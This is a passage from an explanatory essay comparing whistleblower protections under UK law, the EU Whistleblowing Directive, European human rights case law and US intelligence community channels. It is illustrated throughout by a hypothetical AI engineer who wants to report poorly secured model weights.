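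The complaint is too strong if taken literally. Section 47B covers any detriment, so the engineer could claim over a demotion or a lost bonus while still employed. An employee needs no minimum length of service to claim for dismissal over a protected disclosure. Within seven days of dismissal, an employee can also apply for interim relief, an order that can keep wages coming until the full hearing if the claim looks likely to succeed. An employer can't easily defeat a claim by giving a false reason for the dismissal either. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), a worker made disclosures, her manager invented performance problems, and a colleague who didn't know the real motive dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal could treat the hidden motive as the reason for the dismissal.

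The strongest answer to the critics is that the prospect of paying compensation deters employers from retaliating. Irwin Mitchell's *How effective is the law at protecting whistleblowers?* (2025) points out that compensation has no upper limit, which ought to matter when the dismissed worker is a highly paid AI engineer. But an employer will also consider how likely it is to lose. Paterson, in *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, says that around 4 per cent of whistleblowing claims succeed and that claimants' legal costs are tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. At that success rate, a possible award of £500,000 has an expected cost to the employer of £20,000.

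That sum understates the pressure on employers, because many claims never reach a judgment. Grant Thornton notes that some claimants receive settlements before the final hearing, and an employer may pay a lot to avoid one. To use invented figures, if 60 of every 100 claims were settled or withdrawn and 4 succeeded at a hearing, claimants would win 10 per cent of the cases that tribunals decided. Grant Thornton used a generative AI model to try to extract better information from tribunal judgments published between 2017 and 2023, but the results were too inaccurate to use.

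The number of tribunal claims is also hard to interpret. Hodge (2026), in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, describes a very large increase and three possible causes: better reporting channels and protection, worse corporate governance, and AI tools that make complaints quicker to write.

The law also does little for a worker whom other companies refuse to hire. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council*, the Court of Appeal decided that job applicants outside the National Health Service have no whistleblowing protection. Protect had intervened to argue that they should. This could matter a lot to the engineer, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If the engineer gets a reputation as a troublemaker, a rival can reject the engineer for that reason without breaching the Act.

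So the critics are right that the Act gives the engineer little assurance beforehand. Under sections 43G and 43H, it gives the least to someone deciding whether to go public. But the critics are wrong to treat the remedies as worthless, because a claim under the Act gives the engineer some bargaining power.

### Reforms since 2025

Grant Thornton gathered its evidence in late 2023 from 67 publications, 35 interviews and six focus groups, and the government published the study in July 2025. Grant Thornton reached no overall verdict on the law, partly because people whose employers quietly fixed a problem are hard to find, so the evidence came mostly from people with bad experiences. Despite this limitation, Dearden (2025) accepted in *Disclosure of Information*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended".

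Changes to the law so far have been narrow. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list in section 43B from 6 April 2026, according to the government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*. The same Act will restrict confidentiality agreements in harassment and discrimination cases, and CMS expects that part to take effect in 2027, according to its *Discrimination and harassment changes*. Neither change would affect a report about model weights. The House of Lords voted for broader whistleblowing protection during the bill's passage, but the Commons rejected the amendment, according to Protect's *A consultation on whistleblowing law has today been announced by the Government*.

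The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's consultation *Whistleblowing* (2026), open from 12 October 2026 to 8 January 2027, seeks views on reforming the whole whistleblowing framework and on a scheme under which the Serious Fraud Office would pay people who report economic crime. *'Moral hazard'* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that the government is also considering whether to make false reports, or harassment of whistleblowers, a crime under that scheme.

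Lawyers disagree about the payments. Some lawyers quoted by Ward-Brennan fear that juries will distrust paid witnesses and that rewards will damage trust inside companies. Hodge (2026), in *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers*, found white-collar crime lawyers who considered the scheme a significant and "inevitable" step. The worry about trust fits Iwasaki's model, in which very large rewards discourage internal reporting but moderate ones encourage it, so the proposed caps on payments could matter more than the decision to pay whistleblowers at all. The London engineer would be eligible only if the weak security involved an economic crime, such as the company lying to investors about it.

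A duty to investigate would do more for the engineer, who can already tell the employer safely but has no assurance of an answer. In an open letter with other anti-corruption organisations, Protect (2025) asks for such a duty on all employers and for compulsory whistleblowing procedures at large ones. It reports that 40 per cent of callers to its advice line in 2024 said they had been ignored, although people who received a satisfactory answer have little reason to call. Investigating every report would cost employers money, and they could comply with the law by holding a careless inquiry. But Protect estimates that ignored warnings cost the public £426 million in cases including the Post Office scandal and the collapse of the contractor Carillion. It also notes that the European Union, Japan and the United Arab Emirates already enforce whistleblowing systems.

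## The European Union rule: employer or regulator first, the public after

Protect wants Britain to make employers investigate whistleblowers' reports, and the European Union already does. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires employers and regulators to follow up on a report and tell the worker, by a fixed deadline, what they are doing about it. If a regulator takes no appropriate action in time, the worker can go public and keep legal protection. Member states must write the Directive's rules into their own law, so workers rely on national versions, which may be more generous than the Directive but not less.

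The Directive itself claims that good inner tiers make public disclosures rarer. Its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, describe feedback to the worker as a way to build trust and reduce "unnecessary" public disclosures, and give this as one reason for the deadlines. Their only evidence is a mention of unnamed studies in which most whistleblowers reported internally.

### Who and what the Directive covers

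The Directive protects many people besides employees, including self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and former staff. It also covers job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment, and colleagues, relatives and helpers whom an employer might punish in the whistleblower's place. The retaliation it bans includes blacklisting across an industry, but the wording refers to a formal or informal agreement, so a single rival that refused on its own to hire an AI engineer would be harder to challenge.

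The Directive covers a narrower range of subjects. A report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed area, such as product safety, public health, personal data or the security of network and information systems, or one that affects the EU's finances or internal market. An act that is formally legal but defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach. Workers can also report breaches that are very likely to happen and attempts to conceal breaches. The Directive would not protect someone who reported the release of a hazardous model if the release neither broke nor undermined a relevant EU rule. The AI Act has since brought breaches of its own rules within the Directive's scope.

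Most member states' laws go further than the directive requires. *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026), by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, describes several of these laws. France protects reports of a threat or harm to the public interest even if nobody has broken the law. Denmark also protects reports of serious breaches of Danish law, because whistleblowers can't always tell whether a rule is Danish or European.

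Suppose the engineer in the British example worked at the company's Paris office. Under the Directive, the engineer would need to connect the unguarded model weights to a breach of EU law, perhaps of the rules on information security, but under French law a threat to the public interest would be enough. The Directive also requires the engineer to have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, though the motive for reporting does not matter.

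### A free choice between employer and regulator

Private employers with 50 or more workers must set up an internal channel. Public bodies must too, although member states can exempt small ones. Some businesses, including financial firms, need a channel whatever their size. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share the resources for receiving and investigating reports, and any employer may pay an outside firm to run its channel. An AI start-up with 30 staff normally wouldn't need a channel, even if its model were very capable, but its staff could go straight to a regulator.

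Under Article 9, the employer must keep the worker's identity confidential, acknowledge the report within seven days and have an impartial person or department follow it up diligently. The employer must also give the worker feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If the employer never acknowledges the report, the three months start when the seven days end, so the employer can't postpone the feedback deadline by ignoring the report.

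Feedback means telling the worker what action the employer has taken or plans to take, and why. The employer must look into the problem and explain its response, but the rule doesn't require it to fix the problem. Closing the case for lack of evidence counts as follow-up. An employer that is still deciding after three months can tell the worker so and say when to expect more.

Article 7 requires member states to encourage workers to report internally first when the employer can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation, but Article 10 lets workers go directly to a regulator. The order of the first two tiers is therefore only advice, whereas a worker who goes public without first telling a regulator must meet one of the exceptions in Article 15.

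Regulators also have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. They must tell the worker the final outcome of any investigation. Member states may let regulators close minor or repetitive cases and, when there are many reports, deal with serious ones first, but the deadlines still apply.

An authority that receives a report it has no power to deal with must pass it securely to one that does and inform the worker. The Paris engineer therefore wouldn't need to work out which authority is responsible for stolen model weights, as long as one is. Authorities must also not use or disclose trade secrets beyond what proper follow-up requires, so a sensitive test record is safer with them than with a newspaper.

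### When a worker can go public

Article 15 protects a public disclosure if any one of these conditions holds:

- The worker has reported to a regulator, with or without telling the employer first, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline.
- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because of an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
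- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to a regulator would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success. The examples given are that someone may hide or destroy evidence, or that the authority may be colluding in the breach or involved in it.

The table shows how the first condition would work for an engineer who makes a first report on 1 March. It assumes that the regulator's three months start when it acknowledges the report, as the employer's do. Article 11 does not specify when the regulator's period starts.

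| Latest date for each step | Regulator only | Employer first, then regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Employer acknowledges the report | – | 8 March |
| Employer gives feedback | – | 8 June |
| Engineer reports to the regulator | 1 March | 8 June |
| Regulator acknowledges the report | 8 March | 15 June |
| Regulator gives feedback | 8 June | 15 September |
| Regulator gives feedback in a justified longer case | 8 September | 15 December |

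The wait before going public is at least a little over three months. It can reach nine and a half months for someone who gives the employer the full time to respond and then reports to a slow regulator. An engineer who wants the shorter wait could report to both the employer and the regulator on 1 March.

Telling only the employer never satisfies the first condition, however badly the employer responds. British law is more lenient on this point, since an earlier internal report can be enough. But a British worker must also show that going public was reasonable in all the circumstances, and Article 15 has no such general test. The EU worker has to involve a regulator but can better predict whether going public will be protected.

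The dates in the table are not a guarantee, because a tribunal or court could still find that the regulator had taken appropriate action. According to the recitals, this depends on objective criteria linked to the regulator's duty to check the allegation and end any breach. A regulator that had opened a serious investigation by June would probably meet these criteria, even if hundreds of staff could still copy the weights. The article is also unclear about a worker who has told both the employer and the regulator. It refers to the employer's deadline "or" the regulator's, which might mean that the worker can go public once the employer's deadline has passed, though waiting for both would be safer.

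An AI company could release a model or lose its weights within three months, so the exception for danger is likely to matter most. The Paris engineer has a good argument that the damage would be irreversible, because nobody can recall a stolen model once copies are circulating. The company might reply that the weakness had existed for months without a theft and that nothing was imminent. The engineer would still have an advantage over the London colleague, because the Paris engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the failure may be a danger of the required kind, while the London colleague needs it to be exceptionally serious in fact.

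The scope of the last condition is less clear. Almost any whistleblower can point to some risk of retaliation, and the article sets no minimum. Its examples of a regulator unlikely to help involve concealment or collusion, but they follow the words "such as", so an authority with nobody able to judge a model's security might also qualify. If courts accepted that reading, workers in a new technical field could often skip the regulator, but if courts required something like collusion, an engineer could spend months waiting for officials who did not understand the report.

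Article 15 does not apply where a person gives information directly to the press under a national system that protects freedom of expression.

### What the worker may reveal

Under Article 21, a worker who meets these conditions can break a confidentiality agreement without liability if they had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. Disclosing a trade secret is lawful on the same condition. Under the recitals, this protection does not cover superfluous information.

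The necessity test is the Directive's main limit on how much sensitive detail a worker can publish. Like the British reasonableness test, it would probably protect the Paris engineer for giving a newspaper a general warning but not for revealing the server's address. But the test depends on what the worker reasonably believed, and a worker whose general warnings nobody took seriously might reasonably conclude that more proof was necessary.

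Article 21 also protects whistleblowers from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. According to the recitals, this protection can cover copying documents in breach of contract, reading a colleague's emails and photographing the premises, but national criminal law still applies to hacking and trespassing. The British teacher who broke into his school's network might therefore have fared no better in France. An engineer who copied the access records would be in a stronger position than one who took home the weights, because the records would be enough to reveal the problem.

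If the employer punishes the worker, the worker has to show only that they made a report or public disclosure and then suffered harm. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. No employment contract can waive these rights. Member states must penalise both retaliation and reports that the worker knew to be false.

### National security and classified information

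Article 3 leaves national security to the member states and does not affect their laws on classified information. If the Paris company did secret work for the defence ministry, the engineer could not rely on Article 21 to excuse a breach of those laws. Some reports about defence procurement also fall outside the Directive.

The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) found problems with these exclusions in about half of the member states. Some exclude all information related to national security or all classified information, even when it concerns a subject that the Directive covers. A few exclude whole groups of people, such as military or intelligence staff. The Commission wants states to balance secrecy against enforcement, but the worker would have to check national law to see how their state strikes that balance.

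### The right to go public under human rights law

A worker whom the Directive doesn't protect may still have a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, decides whether a state has violated that right. Its rulings also apply to Britain.

The leading case is that of Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, who lost his job after giving a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. In its *Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Moldova had violated his freedom of expression and awarded him €10,000 plus costs. In a later judgment about Guja, the court recalled that he had had no alternative channel, so even going to a newspaper could be justified.

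The 2008 judgment set out six criteria, which Yurttaguel (2024) lists:

1. the reporting channel the worker used
2. the public interest in the information
3. whether the information was authentic
4. whether the worker acted in good faith
5. the damage to the employer
6. how severe the punishment was

A court weighs these criteria together, so the outcome is less predictable than under Article 15. It also considers the whistleblower's motive, which does not matter under the Directive. But the criteria do not require the employer to have breached EU law, and they set no fixed waiting period.

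Two later cases show how the Court treats internal channels that have failed. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), a nurse in a Berlin care home repeatedly complained to managers about staff shortages, then reported the company to prosecutors for fraud. The company dismissed her. The Court found a violation, partly because further internal complaints would not have worked. The case mainly concerned a report to the authorities, so it supports the regulatory tier more directly than public disclosure.

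*Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013) is more striking because Bucur worked for the Romanian intelligence service. He noticed that it was tapping the phones of journalists and politicians and told his superior, who reprimanded him. A member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service then advised him to hold a press conference. He held one, played recordings, and received a suspended prison sentence. The Court held that Romania had violated his freedom of expression and did not accept that a formal complaint to the committee would have been effective. So human rights law can protect an intelligence officer who goes public, even though the Directive leaves classified information to national law.

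Raphaël Halet's case is the most relevant to AI, because his employer had done nothing illegal. He worked for the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 documents about multinational companies' taxes. By then, a former colleague had copied about 45,000 pages, and the press had reported on the tax deals. The Luxembourg courts fined Halet €1,000. Voorhoof (2023), in *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection*, recounts that a first Strasbourg judgment in 2021 alarmed experts on whistleblowing and media freedom, and that the Court's Grand Chamber then ruled for Halet by twelve votes to five.

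In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the majority of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Halet could go to the media because his employer, PwC, had done nothing illegal. It also found that the documents had made an essential contribution to a debate already under way, and that the public interest in them outweighed the data theft, the breach of professional secrecy and the harm to PwC's clients. An engineer whose company lawfully released a hazardous model could make a similar argument. But the Court also weighs the damage a disclosure does, and a full record of the model's tests would be much harder to defend than Halet's tax returns because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

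A Strasbourg victory also comes very late. Halet handed over the documents in 2012 and won in 2023. In the meantime PwC dismissed him, and a settlement limited its claim to one euro but let it register a €10 million mortgage on his assets. Another employee who knew this might well stay silent or leak anonymously.

### Late and uneven national laws

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to put the Directive into national law, and two more years to require internal reporting channels at companies with 50 to 249 workers. The Commission reports that only three had adopted complete laws by the first deadline. Eight more followed in 2022 and 13 in 2023. According to the European Economic and Social Committee, Estonia and Poland were the last to finish, in 2024. The Commission began legal proceedings against 24 states and took six of them to the EU's Court of Justice.

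Many of the laws also differ from the Directive in ways that affect the choice between tiers. The Commission found that several states wrongly require workers to report internally first, or allow them to report directly to a regulator only in certain circumstances. Most made mistakes in the rules for internal procedures, such as the time limits for acknowledging reports. Several left out circumstances in which Article 15 allows a worker to go straight to the public, and some did not extend the exemptions from liability to public disclosures. A worker who relied on the Directive's text before calling a journalist could therefore be badly mistaken about their protection under national law.

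In April 2026, the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, a civil society project, considered none of the 27 national laws fully compliant in its *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). It also reported that no enforcement action had yet been taken over the laws' content, only over their lateness. Still, the Directive has changed the law. Only half of EU countries had explicit whistleblower protection beforehand, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026), and all of them had it by 2025.

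The Commission's 2024 report assessed the wording of national laws but not how they worked in practice, because the laws were too new and there was too little information. A second report, on the laws' impact, was due by 17 December 2025 and is almost a year late. In *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, Slovenia's anti-corruption commission describes a meeting on 27 November 2026 at which national experts were still discussing preliminary findings from the study for the second report. In *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, the Whistleblowing International Network says it expects the final report by the end of 2026 and relays a warning from civil society groups that a drive to cut red tape could weaken the protections.

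### More reports, but no count of public disclosures

Some authorities have received more reports since the new laws took effect. The Economic and Social Committee gathered these figures from the organisations it surveyed:

- Latvia received 409 submissions in 2024, 4 per cent more than in 2023.
- In Romania, reports to external channels nearly doubled in 2024.
- France's anti-corruption agency recorded a 180 per cent rise in 2024.

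Reports to Denmark's national scheme also rose significantly in 2024, which the authority that runs it linked to greater public awareness after it rebranded the scheme. None of these increases shows that fewer people went public, because the extra reports may come from people who would otherwise have said nothing.

It is also unclear how many reports get a useful response. Of the 40 organisations that answered the committee's questionnaire, 19 believed that reports in their country regularly led to investigations or corrective action, 4 disagreed and 17 did not know. These are opinions from a small group. A third of the respondents were public authorities, some of which may have been judging their own work.

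No EU statistic measures public disclosures before and after the Directive. Under Article 27, member states send the Commission the number of reports to authorities, the resulting investigations and their outcomes, and any money lost or recovered, if these figures are available centrally. The figures do not cover internal reports or public disclosures. A national authority or researcher may have counted public disclosures in one country, but the figures the Commission collects for its evaluation cannot show whether the Directive made public disclosures rarer.

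People who work with the laws disagree about what has happened. Romanian officials told the committee that a system that works well can reduce the need for dramatic media coverage. Danish civil society groups believe that journalists already receive less information, but they blame Danish confidentiality rules and consider the decline harmful. They cite cases in which press investigations led to reform after internal channels had reportedly achieved nothing. If they are right, the decline in public disclosures in Denmark has little to do with employers answering reports.

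Member states adopted their national laws at different times between 2021 and 2024, so a researcher could count news stories based on inside sources in each country and check whether the number fell after its law took effect, compared with countries whose laws were not yet in force. Anonymous sources would be difficult to classify, and many countries already had some whistleblower protection. But the comparison would come closer to testing the recitals' claim than another count of reports to regulators.

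## Channels for classified information, where going public is not protected

European Union law leaves rules on classified information to the member states, and British law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. The United States has elaborate channels for people who handle secrets. An intelligence officer can report wrongdoing to an inspector general, an internal watchdog with its own legal powers, and then to Congress. But no American statute protects an officer who gives classified evidence to a newspaper, even if every official channel has failed.

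The argument for this arrangement resembles the one in the Directive's recitals. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for Congress, argues that staff who trust the process are more likely to follow it, while those who don't may stay silent or take classified information outside. DeVine qualifies this with "arguably" and gives no figures.

### Ordinary civil servants and the air marshal's case

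For unclassified information, American law is more generous than British or EU law. The Whistleblower Protection Act, whose text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, forbids federal agencies to punish an employee for "any disclosure" that the employee reasonably believes shows lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That includes a disclosure to a reporter. The employee doesn't have to try a supervisor or regulator first, and motive doesn't matter. (The Act covers federal employees, not the staff of a private AI company.)

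The Act does not protect people who go public if a law specifically prohibits the disclosure, or if an executive order requires secrecy for the sake of defence or foreign affairs, which is how the government classifies information. It also excludes the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several other agencies, whose staff have separate rules.

| Recipient | Ordinary agency, unclassified information | Ordinary agency, classified information | Intelligence agency |
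|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Protected | Protected | Protected under separate statutes |
| Congress | Protected | Protected only if a non-intelligence agency classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods | Protected for the intelligence committees, with security conditions on classified complaints |
| Press | Protected unless a law specifically prohibits it | Not protected | Not protected |

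The leading case on sensitive but unclassified information is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals, who guard passenger flights, about an al-Qaeda hijacking plot. A few days later it cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. Robert MacLean, a marshal based there, asked a supervisor why and learned that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done.

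MacLean told a reporter at the news channel MSNBC. Members of Congress criticised the cancellations after the story appeared, and within 24 hours the TSA had put marshals back on the flights. The agency learned that MacLean was the source only when he admitted it during a later investigation, and it fired him in April 2006.

TSA regulations banned the release of "sensitive security information", including details of marshals' missions. The government argued that the disclosure was therefore "specifically prohibited by law". Seven of the nine justices disagreed, because Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence and only "law" in this exception, so an agency's own regulation did not count. Otherwise any agency could escape the Act by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The government warned that the decision would leave secrecy to the judgement of each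 of the TSA's 60,000 employees. The Court called this a legitimate concern but left it to Congress or the president.

The government had reason to call MacLean's warning dangerous, since a hijacker who read the story would have known that many long flights had no marshals. The risk lasted only a day because the agency reversed its decision. But if an official had properly classified the same fact, MacLean would have lost his case, however dangerous the cancellations were and however poor the answers he got inside the agency. American law therefore makes protection depend on whether information is classified, and the executive branch, which is often the subject of the complaint, decides that.

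The TSA fired MacLean again after he won his case, according to Radack and McClellan in *The Myth of “Internal Channels” for National Security Whistleblowers*, and he was unemployed as of 2019.

### Three weeks to Congress, on paper

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a route to Congress for employees and contractors of intelligence agencies. It applies to an "urgent concern", which can be any of three things: a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity; a false statement to Congress about such an activity; or a reprisal for reporting an urgent concern. A difference of opinion about policy doesn't count. DeVine sets out the steps:

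1. The employee submits the complaint to an inspector general.
2. Within 14 days, the inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible and, if it does, sends it to the head of the agency.
3. Within seven days, the agency head sends it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee can contact the committees directly. The employee must first notify the agency head through the inspector general, and must follow the head's directions on protecting classified material.

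Under the American rules, a credible complaint should reach Congress within three weeks. By comparison, a worker under the EU Directive could spend nine and a half months going through the employer and a slow regulator before being free to go public. The American process also puts the complaint before elected politicians who can hold hearings and cut budgets.

The direct route in the last step can be slow because the statute sets no deadline for the agency head to give directions. The law also bars courts from reviewing how officials handle a complaint. An agency head with a conflict of interest can return the complaint to the inspector general, who forwards it through the Defense Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the 18 intelligence agencies and offices. This does little to avoid the conflict if the complaint is about the Director.

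### Protection against retaliation came later

Despite its name, the 1998 Act offered no specific protection against punishment. Congress and President Obama added it in stages:

- **2010:** Congress created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community and banned reprisals for reporting to that office, in general terms.
- **2012:** Presidential Policy Directive 19 banned agencies from punishing employees, or removing their security clearances, for reporting to a supervisor, an inspector general or the Director. It required each agency to have a process for reviewing complaints of retaliation.
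- **2014:** Congress put these protections into statute and extended them to reports made to the intelligence committees or their members.
- **2018:** Congress gave contractors similar protection.
- **2022:** Congress banned threats of reprisal as well, and gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

Someone who loses a clearance can no longer do the job, and probably can't do a similar one elsewhere, but the remedies for retaliation are weak. Suppose an NSA analyst loses a clearance after complaining to the inspector general. The inspector general can find retaliation and recommend restoring the clearance, but under the 2012 directive the head of the NSA only has to "carefully consider" the recommendation. The analyst can then ask for a panel chaired by the intelligence community's inspector general, who may refuse to convene one. If the panel meets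 and finds for the analyst, the agency can reject its recommendation too. The 2014 statute did not let the analyst sue over the clearance.

Radack and McClellan represent national security whistleblowers, so they see many people whom the system has failed, though they accept that some use it successfully. Their main objection is that the office receiving a complaint belongs to the same agency, or at least the same branch of government, as the people complained about. One of their clients, John Parkinson of the FBI, told a superior that the bureau's pilots were misusing government aircraft, and lost his job. He won his case over the dismissal in court after seven years, but the FBI then revoked his clearance, which left him little choice but to retire.

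### Thomas Drake and Edward Snowden

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, believed the agency was wasting huge sums on a surveillance programme called Trailblazer and had passed over a cheaper system with better privacy safeguards. He told his superiors and the agency's inspector general, gave evidence to the Defense Department's inspector general, and spoke to congressional staff. The Defense Department inspector general's audit, completed in 2004, supported much of the criticism but was classified.

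Drake later communicated with a *Baltimore Sun* reporter but maintained that he gave her nothing classified. In 2010 the government charged him under the Espionage Act, which allows no public-interest defence. The case collapsed the following year, and he pleaded guilty to misdemeanour computer misuse. According to Radack and McClellan, who were among his lawyers, the Defense Department inspector general's office had referred him for prosecution. He had to take his retaliation complaint to the same office and received no remedy, although he had lost his income and retirement savings.

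Radack and McClellan leave out Drake's contact with a reporter, which makes his case more complicated than a prosecution for using official channels. It is a better example of escalation, because Drake went to the reporter after official channels had led to an investigation but no visible correction.

Edward Snowden saw Drake's treatment as a warning. In 2013, while working at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, he gave journalists a very large collection of classified documents. He said he had first raised concerns with more than ten officials. The NSA said it could find only one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers how executive orders ranked against statutes. Neither side has produced a formal complaint.

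People still argue about whether Snowden had a usable channel. His critics are right that a channel existed, because the 1998 Act covered contractors and he could lawfully have taken a complaint to an inspector general and then to the committees. But Snowden was largely right that using it could have ended his career. DeVine notes that the 2012 directive did not mention contractors, who had no specific protection from reprisals until January 2018.

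A safe route might not have produced any action either. The committees already knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and a secret court had repeatedly approved it, so a complaint would have told them little new. After publication, an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised, and Congress ended it that year. This is a strong argument for disclosing the phone programme publicly, but a weak one for disclosing the many documents Snowden took about spying on foreign targets. Even perfect protection for contractors would not have settled which documents he needed to release.

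### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained to the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, and his son. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, within the 14 days allowed.

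Maguire should then have forwarded it within seven days, but he first asked the White House's lawyers, who told him that executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications confidential, covered much of it. The Justice Department said the complaint wasn't an urgent concern because it was about the president, not an intelligence activity. Atkinson disagreed and told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed. The press then reported that it involved the president's dealings with a foreign leader. Maguire sent the complaint to Congress on 25 September, about three weeks late, after the administration released its record of the call.

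The complaint eventually reached Congress through the channel, and the House impeached Trump. But this required an inspector general willing to contradict the Director, and publicity probably helped. The law that gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an "urgent concern" removed one ground for delay.

The personal consequences continued for years. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020, according to a CNN report carried by WCBM. In April 2026, Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas reported for CNN that Tulsi Gabbard, by then the Director, had asked the Justice Department to investigate the complaint and Atkinson's handling of it. Her office defended the request in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (ODNI, 2026), arguing that Atkinson had relied on second-hand evidence and biased witnesses. A referral is not a criminal charge, but an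 intelligence officer considering a complaint about a powerful person now knows that using the official route can lead to a request for a criminal investigation almost seven years later.

### A complaint about the Director

The next major dispute involved Gabbard herself. In April 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint with the inspector general's office, alleging that, for political purposes, officials had restricted a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. Whistleblower Aid (2026), a legal charity representing the employee, gives a chronology in a letter to Gabbard's office. The chronology is an advocate's account, but much of it quotes the inspector general's letter to Congress.

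- **21 May 2025:** The employee completed the complaint.
- **4 June:** The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they were credible.
- **6 June:** The employee asked to contact the committees directly. The inspector general's office asked Gabbard's office for the security directions the law requires.
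- **9 June:** After receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible. The second remained undetermined. The employee's lawyers say they did not learn of this until the following February.
- **June 2025 to January 2026:** The inspector general's office asked for the directions at least once a month and did not get them.
- **2 February 2026:** Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, sent a letter to the intelligence committees about the complaint, and officials let a small group of lawmakers read it.

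The lawmakers were the "Gang of Eight," which consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the most senior members of the intelligence committees. They had to return the complaint after reading it.

Gabbard denied hiding the complaint. She said that neither inspector general had found it credible, and that it had to stay in a safe because the employee had included highly sensitive intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. The employee's lawyers reply that the original complaint was one page and contained no such intelligence, and that investigators asked for the rest. Fox partly supported Gabbard, saying that he would not have classed the complaint as urgent, and partly blamed a government shutdown, staff changes and legal complexity for the delay (Newsday, 2026; The Independent, 2026). Fox had been an aide to Gabbard, according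 to Nextgov's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026), but he respected his predecessor's decision and sent the complaint on.

The allegations may well be wrong, but that doesn't excuse the delay, because the law lets an employee approach the committees even when the inspector general has not found the complaint credible. Gabbard's lawyers noted that the statute sets no timetable for the directions, and the employee's lawyers conceded that this might be technically correct. The official accused in the complaint therefore controlled the last step to Congress and faced no deadline.

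Two senior Democrats, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, wrote to Gabbard on 24 February and complained that the employee still had no directions more than eight months after asking for them (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). Gabbard had said that her former acting general counsel never told her the directions were outstanding. Her office had also refused to show the lawmakers the full intelligence report, citing executive privilege. Gabbard has since left the post, and Bill Pulte became acting Director in June (Reed, *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications*, 2026).

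Despite the secrecy, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence in early February, and other outlets then reported that the underlying intelligence involved discussions about Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm this because the copy they saw was heavily redacted. It isn't clear who told the reporters, so it is also unclear whether the blocked channel caused the leak. According to the lawyers, the employee kept asking for permission.

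### What the leak counts can and can't show

When an intelligence agency suspects that someone has illegally released classified information, it can refer the case to the Justice Department. The yearly number of referrals is the closest thing to an official leak count. The table shows these figures alongside the main changes in whistleblower protection. The figures come from the Justice Department, the government watchdog group POGO, and the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has obtained many of them through information requests.

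| Year | Leak referrals | Change in protection |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 44 | |
| 2010 | 33 | General ban on reprisals |
| 2011 | 41 | |
| 2012 | 46 | Presidential Policy Directive 19 |
| 2013 | 55 | |
| 2014 | 41 | Protection in statute |
| 2015 | 18 | |
| 2016 | 37 or 38 | |
| 2017 | 120 | |
| 2018 | 88 | Protection for contractors |
| 2019 | 71 | |
| 2020 | 55 | |

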